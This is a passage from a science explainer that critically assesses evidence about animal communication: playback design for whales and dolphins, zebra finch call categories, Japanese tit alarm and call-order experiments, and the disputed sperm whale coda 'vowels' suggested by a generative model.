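If *r* and *b* both equal 1 and *n* is 38, the first figure is about 1.03 and the second about 0.05. For a claim about whups in general, 38 broadcasts of one whup provide only about as much evidence as two broadcasts of different whups. More repetitions barely help, because they don't reduce *r*. The same reasoning applies to the number of animals, which was one in this case.

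Kroodsma's critique started a long argument. William Searcy replied that using a single recording isn't a statistical mistake in itself, but limits how far the result generalises. He is right, and the humpback study can support "this whale responded to this sound" without any further recordings. A conclusion about a type of call would need more of them. In 1992 a group of playback researchers published a similar consensus, recommending that an experiment's design match its claim, as it did in the elephant playbacks.

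### Contact without content

Suppose you phoned a stranger in a country whose language you don't speak and repeatedly played a recording of someone saying a local word. The stranger replied at first, then sounded annoyed, then hung up. You would know that you had made contact, but not whether the word meant "hello" or "who's there?", or was a name like "Maria".

Twain's response is compatible with all of these. The Miami Herald later wrote that researchers had decoded a humpback "hello", but the experiment can't distinguish a greeting from the other possibilities. To tell them apart, the researchers would have to play different calls, or the same call in different circumstances. In the dolphin work, a young male reportedly answered 148 playbacks of his mother's whistle with his own signature whistle over 15 minutes. Those researchers at least knew whose whistle they were playing, so they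 could reasonably infer that he was responding to his mother.

McCowan and colleagues draw a different lesson from Twain's departure, that playback should respond to the animal. In most playback experiments the sounds come at fixed or random times, whatever the animal does. The team argues that some signals may matter to an animal only as part of an exchange, so a meaningful call could seem meaningless if the playback doesn't depend on the animal's replies. With Twain they could change only the timing of the whup, and they suspect that hearing the identical call again and again frustrated or bored her. They propose interactive playback with three linked computers, one to record the animal, one to alter the sounds and one to broadcast them, so that pitch as well as timing can change in response to the animal's behaviour.

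This is a good argument for trying interactive playback, and the marmoset researchers had some success with a computer that answered monkeys' calls. But interaction makes the results harder to interpret, because the animal's behaviour influences the treatment it receives. An experimenter who improvises can also steer the exchange unintentionally, as the people who questioned Clever Hans did.

A program following a rule written in advance would remove the improvisation. Researchers could also record the broadcasts from one live exchange and replay them to another whale with the same timing. Both whales would hear the same sounds, but only the first would have a partner that responded to it. If whales consistently stayed longer in live exchanges than in replayed ones, this would show only that they notice when something is answering and that it matters to them.

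### What another trial costs the animals

Twain's wheezy blows are a reminder that playback affects the animal. Kohlsdorf and colleagues warn that artificial dolphin sounds could disrupt social relationships, cause stress or make wild dolphins dependent on people. They rule out playing back aggressive sounds, such as synchronised burst pulses, because these might start fights within a group. This restriction may also limit what researchers can test with DolphinGemma, since burst pulses were among its most impressive outputs.

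If NSWA is an alarm call, every trial frightens a dolphin needlessly, and further trials become harder to justify as the evidence for this grows stronger. Repeated false alarms might also teach the dolphins of Sarasota Bay to ignore the whistle, which would be bad for them and spoil the experiment.

Yet the present samples are too small. Suppose dolphins avoid NSWA 80% of the time and avoid an equally loud, equally unfamiliar whistle 50% of the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% threshold, a team needs roughly

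n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.5) / (0.8 − 0.5)² ≈ 36

observed trials with each whistle. The Sarasota team could see the response in six of its eight NSWA trials, and at that rate it would have to run about 48 with each whistle, or 96 in all, in a community of about 170 dolphins. Sayigh expects responses to depend on age, sex, company and activity as well, and testing each of those separately would multiply the number. Playing both whistles to the same dolphins, weeks apart, should reduce it.

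*On Non-interactive Evaluation of Animal Communication Translators* (Paradise, Gruber and Kalai, 2025) cites possible harm to animals and ecosystems as one reason to look for ways of checking a translator without playback. When researchers do use playback, the risk of harm is a reason to avoid very small experiments as well as very large ones, because a study that can't distinguish an alarm from a loud noise disturbs the animals without answering the question. It is also a reason to publish failures, as McCowan and colleagues did with their unanswered broadcasts, so that other teams don't repeat the same trials on more whales.

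## Zebra finches and Japanese tits: testing what a call means to the listener

A dolphin could swim away from a loudspeaker for several reasons, and some calls should produce no visible response. Chimpanzees give a "hoo" that seems to mean "stay put", so a resting chimpanzee that understood it would keep resting. *Challenges and new opportunities in deciphering the meaning of corvid call sequences* (Salis, Martin and Girard-Buttoz, 2025) also describes a 1971 playback study of crows that covered five types of call but predicted the same response, moving towards the loudspeaker, for four of them. The study could not have told those four apart even if the crows had responded as predicted.

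Two sets of experiments on songbirds avoided this problem. In one, zebra finches sorted their species' calls for a reward, and the researchers studied the birds' mistakes. In the other, wild Japanese tits heard an alarm call and then saw an ambiguous object, a stick on a string.

### Sorting calls for seeds

Zebra finches are sociable birds with about 11 types of call. Julie Elie, who works with the neuroscientist Frédéric Theunissen at the University of California, Berkeley, catalogued the calls by their sound, by what the caller was doing and by how other finches reacted. Finches near each other exchange a soft contact call, the "tet". When they are too far apart to see each other, they use a much louder distance call. The alarm call, or "thuk", sounds a lot like the tet.

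In 2025 Elie, Theunissen and colleagues published a test of whether finches recognise these categories. The 12 birds had to pick out one rewarded type of call from ten others (Beckwith, *Zebra finches categorize their vocal calls by meaning*). A finch pecked a button to start a six-second playback of one type of call. If the call was the rewarded type, the bird got seeds for waiting until the end. Instead of waiting, it could peck again to skip to the next playback. Sanders, in the university's account of the study, compares this to channel surfing. Skipping is worthwhile if rewarded playbacks are rare. They made up 20% of playbacks in an earlier study with a similar set-up, *Zebra finches identify individuals using vocal signatures unique to each call type*.

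The calls came from a collection of about 8,000, recorded from more than 30 birds. The same rendition rarely came up twice, so the finches could not just memorise recordings. According to *Zebra finches reveal a new level of vocal intelligence* (2025), the birds completed 73,329 trials, or about 6,100 each, and beat chance on all 11 call types. They also applied what they had learned to new callers.

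Elie describes the finches as agreeing that "these are my words". Their success alone is weak evidence for that, because a person could learn to sort coughs from sneezes for money, or two kinds of engine noise that meant nothing to her.

### Mistakes that sound does not predict

The finches' mistakes are more informative. When tets earned the seeds, finches confused them with distance calls more often than with thuks. Distance calls sound very different from tets, but both help birds keep in touch. A finch that went by sound should mostly have waited through thuks by mistake, because thuks sound like tets.

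To find out how many of the finches' mistakes could be explained by calls sounding alike, the researchers needed a measure of similarity that did not depend on the birds. They used a classifier to build an acoustic map that placed similar-sounding call types close together, then built a second map from the birds' choices. Calls with similar uses were closer together on the birds' map than on the acoustic one, which the researchers called a "semantic magnet" effect.

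Here is an example with invented numbers. Suppose the classifier mistakes 12% of thuks for tets but only 2% of distance calls, while the finches mistake 3% of thuks and 9% of distance calls. The finches are better than the classifier at the pair that sounds alike and worse at the pair with the same use. Across all pairs of call types, one could separate the two influences by fitting

rate of confusion = a + b × (similarity in sound) + c × (same use),

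where "same use" is 1 for two contact calls, say, and 0 for a contact call and an alarm. If the finches went by sound alone, *c* would be about zero.

Salis and colleagues report that shared meaning explained the finches' errors better than acoustic distance did. Sanders and Beckwith give the direction of the effect but not its size, and popular accounts have exaggerated it. For example, the foundation that funds the Coller-Dolittle Prize announced that finches "never" mistook the short contact call for the alarm, whereas Sanders wrote that they "seldom" did.

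The number of trials also makes the evidence look larger than it is. With 73,329 trials, the team could measure each rate of confusion precisely, but 11 call types form only 55 pairs, and few of those pairs share a use. *Sparse ensemble neural code for a complete vocal repertoire*, which sorts finch calls in the same way, lists three contact calls (the tet, the distance call and a juvenile version), which form only three pairs. More trials with the same calls can't add pairs, just as researchers could not learn about whups in general by broadcasting one whup more times.

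Finches may also judge similarity by different features than the classifier uses. Tets and distance calls could share a feature that finches notice but that had little weight in the classifier. The birds would then confuse the two because they sound alike, and *c* would still be positive. One check would be to give the same task to another songbird species that has never had any use for these calls. If those birds also confused tets with distance calls, sound would explain the confusion better than meaning.

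### Training, arousal and association

Laboratory training could create categories that the birds did not have before. Rewarding each finch with seeds taught it to treat all tets alike, so its success doesn't show whether it did so before training. But training can't easily explain the mistakes. When tets earned seeds, distance calls and thuks both earned nothing, so the finch had the same reason to skip either. Any tendency to confuse tets with distance calls more than with thuks had to come from something other than the seed rewards.

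The team also reversed the rule for some new callers. The finches kept to the old category at first and adapted slowly. This result is weaker evidence of what the calls mean to the finches, because the researchers had already been rewarding them for following that category.

Finches might also sort calls by how excited the calls make them. Alarms are urgent and contact calls usually aren't, so a finch might group two contact calls together without connecting either with keeping in touch. The tet and the distance call probably differ in urgency too, since one is soft chatter between neighbours and the other is a loud call to a bird out of sight, which counts somewhat against this explanation. A better test would compare calls that are equally urgent but have different uses.

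Finches may also link calls they tend to hear in the same situations, as people link thunder with rain. Elie calls the mistakes "proof" of a mental representation of meaning. The mistakes are good evidence that finches group calls by something related to use, but a learned association between situations and sounds might be enough to produce them.

### Letting the animals mark the categories

Theunissen says that nobody had tested before whether animals agree with the categories that experts propose. The finches could have disagreed with Elie's catalogue in two ways. If she had split one call type in two because of a difference that finches can't hear, they would have failed to tell the halves apart. If she had been wrong to group the tet with the distance call, the finches would have had no particular reason to confuse those two calls.

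Researchers could use the same procedure to test categories proposed by a machine. Suppose a program sorts unlabelled finch calls into 30 clusters. Some clusters may reflect background noise or individual voices, and others may divide calls that finches treat as the same. Twelve trained finches could help to find such clusters. Finches can probably learn almost any difference they can hear, including ones they normally ignore. A cluster they can't learn is therefore suspect, but learning one doesn't prove that it is a category of their own. The pattern of calls they confuse with each other is better evidence of that.

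The finches also judged only which calls belong together. They would have made the same mistakes if Elie had labelled both contact calls "courtship". The evidence that these calls are for keeping in touch comes from her observations of when finches give them and what other finches do next.

The study won Elie the 2026 Coller-Dolittle Prize, the annual award in the Doctor Dolittle challenge. In the Jeremy Coller Foundation's *Scientists win US$100,000 in 2026 Coller Dolittle prize for latest step forward* (2026), Jonathan Birch, a philosopher and one of the judges, praises her for asking the finches themselves whether she had the meanings right. Yovel, who chairs the challenge, says the study has "begun to answer" whether the patterns scientists find are meaningful to the birds, which seems fair. The headline of Scientific American's *A scientist deciphered zebra finches’ vocabulary* continues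 "and used it to talk back to them". This overstates the experiment, which played recordings to finches and rewarded them with seeds.

### A stick that moves like a snake

Japanese tits, relatives of chickadees, give a "jar" call apparently only when they meet a snake. They give "chicka" calls for crows, martens and other predators. In *Assessment of predation risk through referential communication in incubating birds*, the biologist Toshitaka Suzuki played both calls to females sitting on eggs in nest boxes. When they heard "jar" calls, they left immediately and gazed at the ground. When they heard "chicka" calls, they looked out of the entrance, and most stayed inside. Both responses make sense because a snake can get into the box, but a crow or marten can't.

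As with the vervets, though, the listener may not be thinking of a predator. A tit would behave the same way if it had simply inherited the rule "at this sound, get out and look down". In 2018 Suzuki published an experiment testing whether the call makes tits expect a snake. He attracted a wild tit by playing calls from a loudspeaker, then used a string to pull a stick up a tree trunk or over the ground, so that it moved somewhat like a snake.

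| Call played | How the stick moved | Did tits approach the stick? |
|---|---|---|
| Snake alarm | Like a snake, on the trunk or the ground | Yes |
| General alarm | Like a snake, on the trunk or the ground | Little or no response |
| Recruitment call | Like a snake | Little or no response |
| Snake alarm | Swinging from side to side | Little or no response |

This test is more informative than an ordinary playback because the response depended on a match between the call and the object. If the snake alarm just made tits curious or agitated, they should have inspected the swinging stick too. If they always investigated anything that moved like a snake, they should have approached the snakelike stick whichever call they heard. *Conspecific alarm calls, but not food-associated calls* notes that coal tits, a different species, also approached the snakelike stick only after the snake alarm.

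Suzuki concluded that the call evokes a visual search image, a mental picture that helps the bird find what it is looking for. The ecologist Rob Magrath told National Geographic (*‘Delightful’ Experiments Reveal What Birds See in Their Mind’s Eye*, 2018) that this interpretation is consistent with the results. The results are also consistent with simpler interpretations.

One possible explanation is that the snake alarm makes tits look down, so they are more likely to notice a stick on the ground. Partly for this reason, Suzuki tested the stick both on the ground and on a tree trunk. The general alarm makes tits turn their heads from side to side, which should help them notice a stick on a trunk, but they didn't approach it there either.

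A second possible explanation, which is harder to exclude, is that the snake alarm makes a tit ready to approach anything long that slides along a surface, without bringing a snake to mind. Suzuki measured approach, so a tit that heard the general alarm may have seen the stick equally well and ignored it. Researchers could test this explanation with a realistic model snake, changing its colour, size and movement one at a time to see which changes affect the response of a tit that has heard the snake alarm. "Image" would be a reasonable word if the call prepares the bird for many features of a snake at once, but too strong if only the movement matters.

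Even a detailed search image would not show that the call is a word for "snake", because a tit might form the same image on hearing a call that meant "look for a snake" or "help me drive the snake away". The experiment does make "I am very frightened" an unlikely translation, because general fright doesn't predict which movement of a stick will interest the bird.

### Does the order of the calls matter?

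Tits also combine calls. A call of three notes, A, B and C, is a general warning, and a string of D notes attracts other tits. When tits gather to harass a predator, they often give the warning followed immediately by the D notes. *Experimental evidence for compositional syntax in bird calls* (Suzuki, Wheatcroft and Griesser, 2016) tested whether listeners combine the two meanings and whether the order matters.

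In the first experiment, 21 tits each heard the warning, the D notes, the combination and background noise, in random order and at least two hours apart. Each bird had its own set of recordings, and all three kinds of call in a set came from the same unfamiliar tit. In the second experiment, 17 tits heard the natural combination and 17 others heard it with the order reversed.

| Playback | Scanning from side to side | Coming within 2 metres of the loudspeaker |
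|---|---|---|
| ABC | More than for noise | No clear difference from noise |
| D | No clear difference from noise | More often than for noise |
| ABC–D | About as much as for ABC | About as often as for D |
| D–ABC | Less than for ABC–D (p < 0.0001) | Less often than for ABC–D (p = 0.014) |

The reversed sequence contained the same notes with the same gaps, so neither the notes nor the gaps can explain the weaker response. However, the observers watched from 10 to 15 metres away and dictated what they saw during the playback, so they could presumably hear which version was playing. Suzuki and colleagues do not mention any blinding. An observer who expected fewer head turns in response to the reversed sequence might have counted fewer, though it would be harder to misjudge whether a bird came within two metres.

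Japanese tits might have learned the whole natural sequence as a single call to mob a predator, and ignored the reversed version because no tit produces it. A 2017 experiment tested this with calls from willow tits, which often forage in the same flocks. *Meaningful syntactic structure in songbird vocalizations?* (Bolhuis, Beckers and colleagues, 2018) describes how Japanese tits scanned and approached when the willow tit's recruitment call followed their own species' warning, but did not respond when the order was reversed or when a different willow tit call followed the warning. The sequence they responded to was also artificial, so unfamiliarity alone can't explain why they ignored the other two. However, they may have heard those two calls in that order from different birds in a mixed flock.

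Suzuki and colleagues call the combination "compositional syntax", a term for combinations whose meaning depends on the parts and how they are put together. Bolhuis and colleagues accept that tits interpret the separate calls but reject the comparison with human grammar. They think tit calls are like salt water, a mixture that keeps the properties of its ingredients, and not like water, a compound unlike the hydrogen and oxygen that form it. They also point out that "How are you?" followed by "I am feeling good" makes sense only in that order, although no rule of grammar joins the two.

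*Compositionality in human and animal communication* sets out a related view, that the tit produces two separate utterances and the listener works out that both concern the same danger. In a later test with 64 flocks, Suzuki and Matsumoto played the two calls from either one loudspeaker or two (*Experimental evidence for core-Merge in the vocal communication system*). Tits did not respond when the calls came from different places, which fits the idea that they treat the sequence as a unit. But *No evidence for language syntax in songbird vocalizations* argues that a tit would also have reason to treat calls from two places as separate messages from two birds. So "Danger! Come here!" and "Come and mob this danger" both remain possible translations. Both sides of the dispute over grammar accept the main behavioural finding that tits respond differently when the order of the calls changes.

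### Which animals could take these tests

The finch method suits animals that people can keep and train, and it can cover a whole repertoire at once. Playbacks, by contrast, have tested the meaning of less than half of chimpanzee call types after 65 years of research on the species. Salis and colleagues recommend the finch method for crows and their relatives, which are good at this kind of task and already live in many research aviaries. But some of these birds have few calls in common. Male rooks, for example, seem to share little of their repertoire even with neighbours in the same group, so a category that one rook recognises may mean nothing to another.

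Captive fruit bats would also be good candidates, because nobody knows whether they use the differences that a program found in their calls. Researchers could reward a bat for picking out calls from quarrels over food, then test it with calls from bats it had not heard in training. Its mistakes might show whether it distinguishes quarrels over food from quarrels over perches or groups them together.

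The stick test works in the wild and needs no training, but it requires a call with a known trigger and an object that resembles the trigger only slightly. Alarm calls for particular predators are the obvious choice, and an equivalent test for a greeting is much harder to think of.

Researchers can't currently run either test on sperm whales. No aquarium keeps them, so nobody can train one to work through 6,000 playbacks for a reward. Researchers also don't know of anything that a particular coda refers to, so they have no equivalent of the stick, and the whales spend most of their time too deep for anyone to watch how they react. It might eventually be possible to test them without training, by playing one type of coda until they stop responding, then switching to another to see whether the response returns. Researchers would first have to find a coda that reliably gets a response.

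## Sperm whale codas: a pattern suggested by a generative model, and the dispute over it

So far, researchers have mostly studied codas by looking for patterns in recordings. A coda lasts less than two seconds, and biologists traditionally classify it by the number and spacing of its clicks. For example, "5R1" is a short coda of five evenly spaced clicks, and "1+1+3" is two widely spaced clicks followed by three in quick succession. Different clans use different types, which whales probably learn from one another, and biologists think the types partly serve to show a whale's clan.

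In *Contextual and combinatorial structure in sperm whale vocalisations* (2024), Sharma and colleagues proposed a more detailed scheme called a "sperm whale phonetic alphabet". They described 8,719 codas from the eastern Caribbean by rhythm, tempo, rubato (a gradual change in duration from one coda to the next) and ornamentation (an occasional extra click). Whales frequently used at least 143 combinations of these features. If all 143 were equally common, a coda could carry up to log₂ 143 ≈ 7.2 bits of information. The true limit is lower, because the two most common coda types make up about 65% of the recorded codas.

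Sharma and colleagues evaluated the scheme on recordings alone, by checking how well it explained the differences between codas and whether the features varied with context. Whales exchanging codas match each other's changes in duration, which would be unexpected if rubato were just imprecise timing. The number of combinations is weaker evidence, because coughing fits also vary in number of coughs, speed and rhythm, and these features combine freely without forming an alphabet.

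The scheme covers when clicks happen and leaves out what each click sounds like. A machine prompted researchers to look at the sound.

### A network that has to hide a code in its clicks

In *Approaching an unknown communication system by latent space exploration and causal inference*, Beguš, Leban and Gero (2026) trained a generative network on 2,209 codas of five common types. The paper had circulated as a preprint since 2023.

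The network has three parts. A generator turns 100 numbers into a short sound. Ninety-five of the numbers are random noise, and the other five are a code of zeros and ones. A discriminator learns to tell the generator's sounds from real codas, which pushes the generator to make better imitations. The third part predicts the code from the generated sound alone. Training penalises the generator when this prediction is wrong, so it has to produce sounds that resemble codas and also vary in a way that reveals the code.

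Nobody tells the network which features of the sound to use for the code. To find out, the researchers took the trained generator and turned up one code number at a time, from −1 to 12.5, while keeping the other four at zero. They used the same 2,500 sets of random noise at every setting and measured the resulting sounds. The effect of a setting *t*, compared with a baseline *t*₀, is

effect(t) = average of Y(t) − average of Y(t₀),

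where *Y* is a measured feature such as the number of clicks. Since the noise is the same at both settings, any difference must come from the code.

Within the range used in training, each code number affected several features at once. At extreme values, one effect of each number tended to dominate. One number mainly controlled how many clicks there were, their spacing and their regularity. Another controlled the average frequency of the clicks, and another how much that frequency varied from click to click. Biologists already used the number and timing of clicks, but the two frequency features were new candidates.

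### Why this gives a hypothesis about whales

The experiment shows what causes changes in the generator's output. Beguš and colleagues say they do not claim that the same causes operate in whales.

The training also rewards any feature that looks real and is easy to recover, whether or not whales use it. Suppose half the recordings had contained engine hum. Adding or removing hum would have worked well as a signal for one of the code numbers, because the discriminator would accept both versions and the third part could easily tell them apart. Frequency differences caused by a whale's depth or the microphone's position could work just as well.

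The team trusts the method mainly because networks of this kind have learned words and other known units from recordings of human speech. This is a useful check that the method can find meaningful features where they exist. A null control would test whether it also finds them where there are none, by training the network on sounds that carry no message, such as dripping taps. The method would very probably still find some "meaningful" features, because the training forces the generator to express the code somehow.

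More impressively, the network generated codas with more than five clicks, although its training set contained none. The clicks in these codas were more regular and more closely spaced, as they are in real codas with many clicks. But the closer spacing follows partly from fitting more clicks into a short clip, and the change in regularity had a fair chance of being in the right direction by luck.

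The researchers also trained a second network from a different random start and found that one of its code numbers again controlled the number of clicks. That is reassuring about the method, but the disputed features involve frequency. The method also requires people to choose which features to measure, so it can't reveal one that nobody thought of. It did give the team a reason to look at the frequencies of real codas.

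### One peak or two

Beguš, Sprouse and colleagues (2025) did this with recordings from tags that whales off Dominica carried between 2014 and 2018, in *Vowel- and Diphthong-Like Spectral Patterns in Sperm Whale Codas*. They started with 1,375 codas by tagged whales and analysed 1,214 of them. They extracted a few milliseconds of sound around each click and joined the pieces, which removes the rhythm and makes differences in tone easier to see and hear.

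The codas fell into two groups. In "a" codas, the clicks had one strong peak below 10 kHz, at 5,780 Hz. In "i" codas they had two, at 3,757 and 6,579 Hz. The team chose the letters because the two lowest resonances of the human voice are close together in the vowel [a] and far apart in [i].

The comparison with vowels comes from how people produce them. The vocal folds make a series of pulses, and the mouth and throat strengthen some frequencies in each pulse. Changing the shape of the mouth changes the vowel. In sperm whales, air passing through a pair of "phonic lips" in the nose makes the clicks, and Beguš and colleagues propose that a nearby air sac acts like the mouth. For a simple tube of length *L*, closed at both ends, the lowest resonance is

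f = c / 2L,

where *c* is the speed of sound in air, about 343 metres per second. Shortening the tube from 2.7 to 2.2 centimetres would raise the resonance from about 6,400 to 7,800 Hz, so small movements could have large effects. This simple model doesn't explain the "i" codas, though. Its second resonance is always double the first, so a peak at 3,757 Hz should come with one at 7,514 Hz, well above the 6,579 Hz that the team measured. The real sac is shaped more like a disc, so the mismatch is not a refutation.

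The team's first argument that whales control the difference is that in 78% of codas, all the clicks belonged to the same class. If each click independently had a 35% chance of having two peaks, all the clicks in a five-click coda would match only 0.65⁵ + 0.35⁵ ≈ 12% of the time. The clicks in a coda clearly share a cause, but it could be something other than the whale's intention that stays the same for a second or two, such as depth or posture.

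The tags also recorded depth and movement, which let the team test some of these causes. The frequency of the peak had essentially no correlation with the whale's heading or roll, and a weak one with its pitch (r = −0.26). The correlation with depth was 0.59, so depth statistically accounts for about 35% of the variation (0.59² ≈ 0.35). This makes sense because air sacs shrink under pressure. Beguš and colleagues reply that both kinds of coda occur at various depths. They also found codas in which the peak rises or falls from click to click, and named these "diphthongs". A whale called TBB made a level coda, a falling one and a rising one in succession during one dive. Depth alone can't explain why the frequency moved in opposite directions, but a few examples aren't enough to measure how much of the a–i difference remains after accounting for depth. Testing how well depth and movement predict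 a coda's class on held-out dives would give a better estimate.

The pattern appeared in all ten whales in the main analysis, with "i" codas making up between 10% and 50% of each whale's total. This is partly because the team excluded three whales that had few codas and no "i" codas. One of them, Soursop, had made 34 codas. Even at a rate of 10%, the lowest among the ten whales, the chance of 34 codas without an "i" would be about 3% if the codas were independent. But the codas probably weren't independent, so Soursop may just have been in a long run of "a" codas.

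One author labeled the codas by eye, and the team checked the labels with software. Agreement ranged from 79.5% to 100% depending on the whale, but the team had chosen the software settings for each whale that best matched the labels. Agreement was lowest for TBB, and labeling all of that whale's codas "a" would have matched 75% of the labels.

### Could it be an echo?

The Science News article *AI eavesdropped on whale chatter. It may have helped find something new* reported criticism from several marine biologists. Luke Rendell of the University of St Andrews, who has studied sperm whales for more than 30 years, called the comparison with vowels "completely nonsense". He pointed out that a sperm whale click consists of several pulses in quick succession, which can add ripples to the frequencies in a recording.

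If a sound arrives by two paths, some frequencies reinforce each other and others cancel out. The peaks are 1/τ apart, where τ is the delay between the two arrivals. For the peaks in "i" codas,

τ = 1 / (6,579 − 3,757) ≈ 0.00035 seconds.

Sound travels about half a metre through water in that time, so an echo that travelled half a metre further than the direct sound could produce two peaks this far apart. A sperm whale's head is easily large enough for such a path.

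The main pulses of a click are too far apart to cause the ripples. They came about 3.1 milliseconds apart in these recordings, which would put the ripples only about 320 Hz apart. The window the team used to classify individual clicks was also too short to include the second main pulse. But other pulses can occur between the main ones. *Off-axis effects on the multipulse structure of sperm whale usual clicks* (2005) explains how sound reflecting off an air sac at the back of the nose can go straight into the water and create an extra pulse, which appears in recordings made away from the whale's axis. That study concerned echolocation clicks, but coda clicks also look different from different angles.

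Beguš told Science News that he had always worried the pattern might be an artefact, and that his team had found it in codas other laboratories recorded with different equipment. That work, unpublished at the time, would help to rule out a fault in the tags, but not echoes from inside a whale's head, which good equipment also records.

A better reply is that a tag stays in roughly the same place on the whale, so the recording angle changes little between one coda and the next. Yet whales switched between "a" and "i" within a few seconds, so something besides the microphone's position must have changed. A second tag, on another whale called Sally, also recorded 17 of TBB's codas, and the two recordings matched almost fully. This is good evidence against an effect of tag position, though it comes from one pair of whales.

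The difference could still be real without being under the whale's control. Air passes through the phonic lips with each click, and the sacs may change size as the air moves. In one common kind of "diphthong", the first click has a higher frequency than the rest. The tube model predicts this pattern if the sac gets larger once the whale starts clicking, whether or not the whale intends it.

A critic who reanalysed the team's public data in early 2026 expected the two classes to disappear under different peak-finding settings, but they did not. In more than half of the settings tried, at least 90% of the peak counts stayed the same. The critic still attributed the classes to interference, for two reasons. First, the upper peak of "i" codas is close to the single peak of "a" codas, as if an echo had added a lower one. Second, 22% of the 1,375 codas contained both one-peak and two-peak clicks,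 which looks more like a continuous effect than a choice between two vowels.

The mixed codas are a fair objection to the claim that the classes are completely separate. Some of the mixing could come from the counting rule, which ignored any peak less than 25% as high as the tallest. If a click's second peak was close to that height, a tiny change would move the click from one class to the other. But if many clicks are that close to the threshold, the boundary between the classes depends partly on where the researchers set it.

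The critic also argued that no muscle could reshape a click lasting five milliseconds. This objection is weaker, because the whale would only need to keep its nose in one shape for a whole coda, as a person keeps their mouth in one shape through hundreds of pulses of the vocal folds. Changes within a coda would have to be faster, but the whale would have the gaps between clicks to make them.

### Arousal and the word "vowel"

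Stephanie King, a marine biologist at the University of Bristol, told Science News that the pattern "might be more likely related to arousal", since many animals sound different when alert than when relaxed. Shane Gero, one of the study's authors, agreed that it might reflect an emotional state, and said the team was collecting data on where the whales are and what they are doing when they make each kind of coda.

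If King is right, the difference would carry information about the caller without resembling a vowel. The rapid switching counts somewhat against her explanation, because a whale would have to become excited and calm down again within seconds. But even a small change in arousal could move a click across the boundary between classes. If arousal is responsible, "i" codas should become more or less common in exciting situations, and other signs of excitement should change with them.

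Denise Herzing, who has studied dolphins for over 40 years, objected to the word "vowel" because readers may conclude that whales have something like human language. She said that unfounded claims about dolphins in the 1960s and 1970s had stopped research on communication in her field for a long time. She still thought the pattern was "well worth exploring".

Beguš and colleagues anticipated this objection. They describe their terms as "analogical and not taxonomic", and write that human vowels distinguish meanings but nobody has shown that coda vowels do. That is a reasonable defence of the paper. The university's announcement is harder to defend. In it, Spowart quotes Beguš as saying that the finding "suggests a complexity that approaches human language", but two kinds of click are not evidence of such complexity.

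### What the 2026 studies add

*The phonology of sperm whale coda vowels* (Beguš, Dąbkowski and colleagues, 2026) looked for further similarities between codas and speech. Part of the analysis focused on four whales with many recorded codas, according to National Geographic's *We're one step closer to understanding the sperm whale 'alphabet'*. The team's poster, *The phonology of sperm whale (Physeter macrocephalus) coda vowels*, reports that about half of 1+1+3 codas were "i" codas, but that the share was lower for several other types. It also reports that "a" codas were generally longer than "i" codas, and that "i" codas formed two groups by length in at least three of the four whales. The researchers compare these groups to short and long vowels.

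These results make a pure recording artefact less likely, because echoes on the way to the microphone shouldn't depend on a coda's duration or number of clicks. But the results don't establish that whales control the sound of their clicks, because depth or arousal could affect both timing and sound. A diving whale with less air might shorten its codas as its air sacs shrink. Comparing "a" and "i" codas of the same type at the same depth would test this.

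The team also found that when a whale switches from one vowel to the other, the odds that the first click of the new coda is in the wrong class are about 3.7 times as high as when the vowel stays the same (p = 0.002). Mismatched clicks at the edge of a coda often match the neighbouring coda. The researchers compare this to coarticulation, in which speakers blend one speech sound into the next.

A gradual drift would produce the same pattern. Suppose the second peak rises slowly from 20% to 30% of the main peak's height over several codas. Clicks will count as "a" until it passes 25%, and as "i" afterwards. If it passes 25% just after a coda starts, the first click will match the previous coda and the others won't. Coarticulation could explain the pattern, but so could any slow change in depth, air or posture.

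*Audiovisual diarization of overlapping click trains* (2026) raises a similar concern. It analyses recordings from three underwater microphones near a pair of whales, and attributes changes in the frequencies of their clicks largely to echoes and to the whales' movement past the microphones. It warns that apparent coarticulation in such recordings can often be an artefact of these effects. The warning applies less to the tagged whales, whose microphones moved with them.

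Two groups outside Project CETI have also analysed the sound of codas. Sinha and Chavan (2026), in *Rhythm of the Deep*, used general audio models to sort clicks from a public collection into 12 groups. Ordinary measurements of frequency and loudness over time could identify a click's group with a balanced accuracy of 13.8%, compared with 10.0% when the groups were shuffled within each recording. So the clicks differ, but only a little once recording conditions are matched. Predictions of a coda's overall sound also improved, from 14.3% using only its timing to 25.8% using the click sounds it contained as well. The test across the four sources of recordings gave p = 0.125, the lowest value a two-sided test of this kind can give with four sources, so a lower value would require more independent recordings. Sinha and Chavan chose the number of groups themselves and say that whales may not perceive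 them, so their results neither confirm nor refute the two vowels.

*Dual-Channel Contrastive Encoding of Sperm Whale Coda* (Quintanilha, Virnelli and Zhang, 2026) tested how well different descriptions of 1,383 codas identify the caller and its social unit, the family group it lives in. The first test split the codas at random between training and testing, and a stricter second test used codas from dates that were not in the training data. The scores in the table combine missed cases and false alarms and are averaged over the categories. A perfect score is 1.

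| Information used | Unit, random split | Unit, new dates | Caller, random split | Caller, new dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timing of clicks | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.44 | 0.38 |
| Frequencies over time | 0.77 | 0.57 | 0.43 | 0.13 |
| Features from WhAM, a coda generator | 0.91 | 0.67 | 0.45 | 0.10 |

On random splits, frequency seems far more useful than timing for identifying the social unit. Most of that advantage disappears on new dates, which suggests that the programs had partly learned to recognise the recording conditions. The scores for identifying callers are harder to compare, because the tests on new dates included fewer whales. Differences in recording conditions can't explain why one whale alternates between "a" and "i" in a single exchange, but they are a good reason to distrust claims that the sound of a click reveals who made it.

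None of these studies tests whether whales respond to the vowels. The 2025 team transcribed an exchange between a tagged whale called Pinchy and an untagged companion. In 17 pairs of overlapping codas, both codas have a clear vowel label. The vowels match in 10 of those pairs, and about 8 matches would be expected if each whale had ignored the other. The evidence that whales respond to timing is better. *Exploring statistical relations between coda sequences of Dominica sperm whale pairs* reports that the timing of one whale's codas helps to predict its partner's next coda.

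Beguš told Scientific American's *Sperm whales may make their own vowel sounds, similar to human language*, "We don't know for certain whether they carry meaning". Mason Youngblood, who studies whale communication and did not take part in the research, said it was "undeniable" that the sounds can convey more information than people had thought. If 35% of codas are "i" codas, the extra capacity is at most about 0.93 bits per coda. But whales can use that capacity only if they can hear the difference between "i" codas and the others from wherever they are, and nobody has shown that yet.

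### WhAM and the realism of artificial codas

WhAM, the coda generator in the table, is more powerful than the model that started the dispute. Paradise, Chen and colleagues, who presented it in 2025, took a model trained on music and trained it further on about 10,000 codas so that it could turn other sounds into coda-like clicks. They measured how closely its output resembled real audio, asked marine biologists to judge the results, and tested whether its internal features could be used to identify a coda's rhythm, social unit and vowel.

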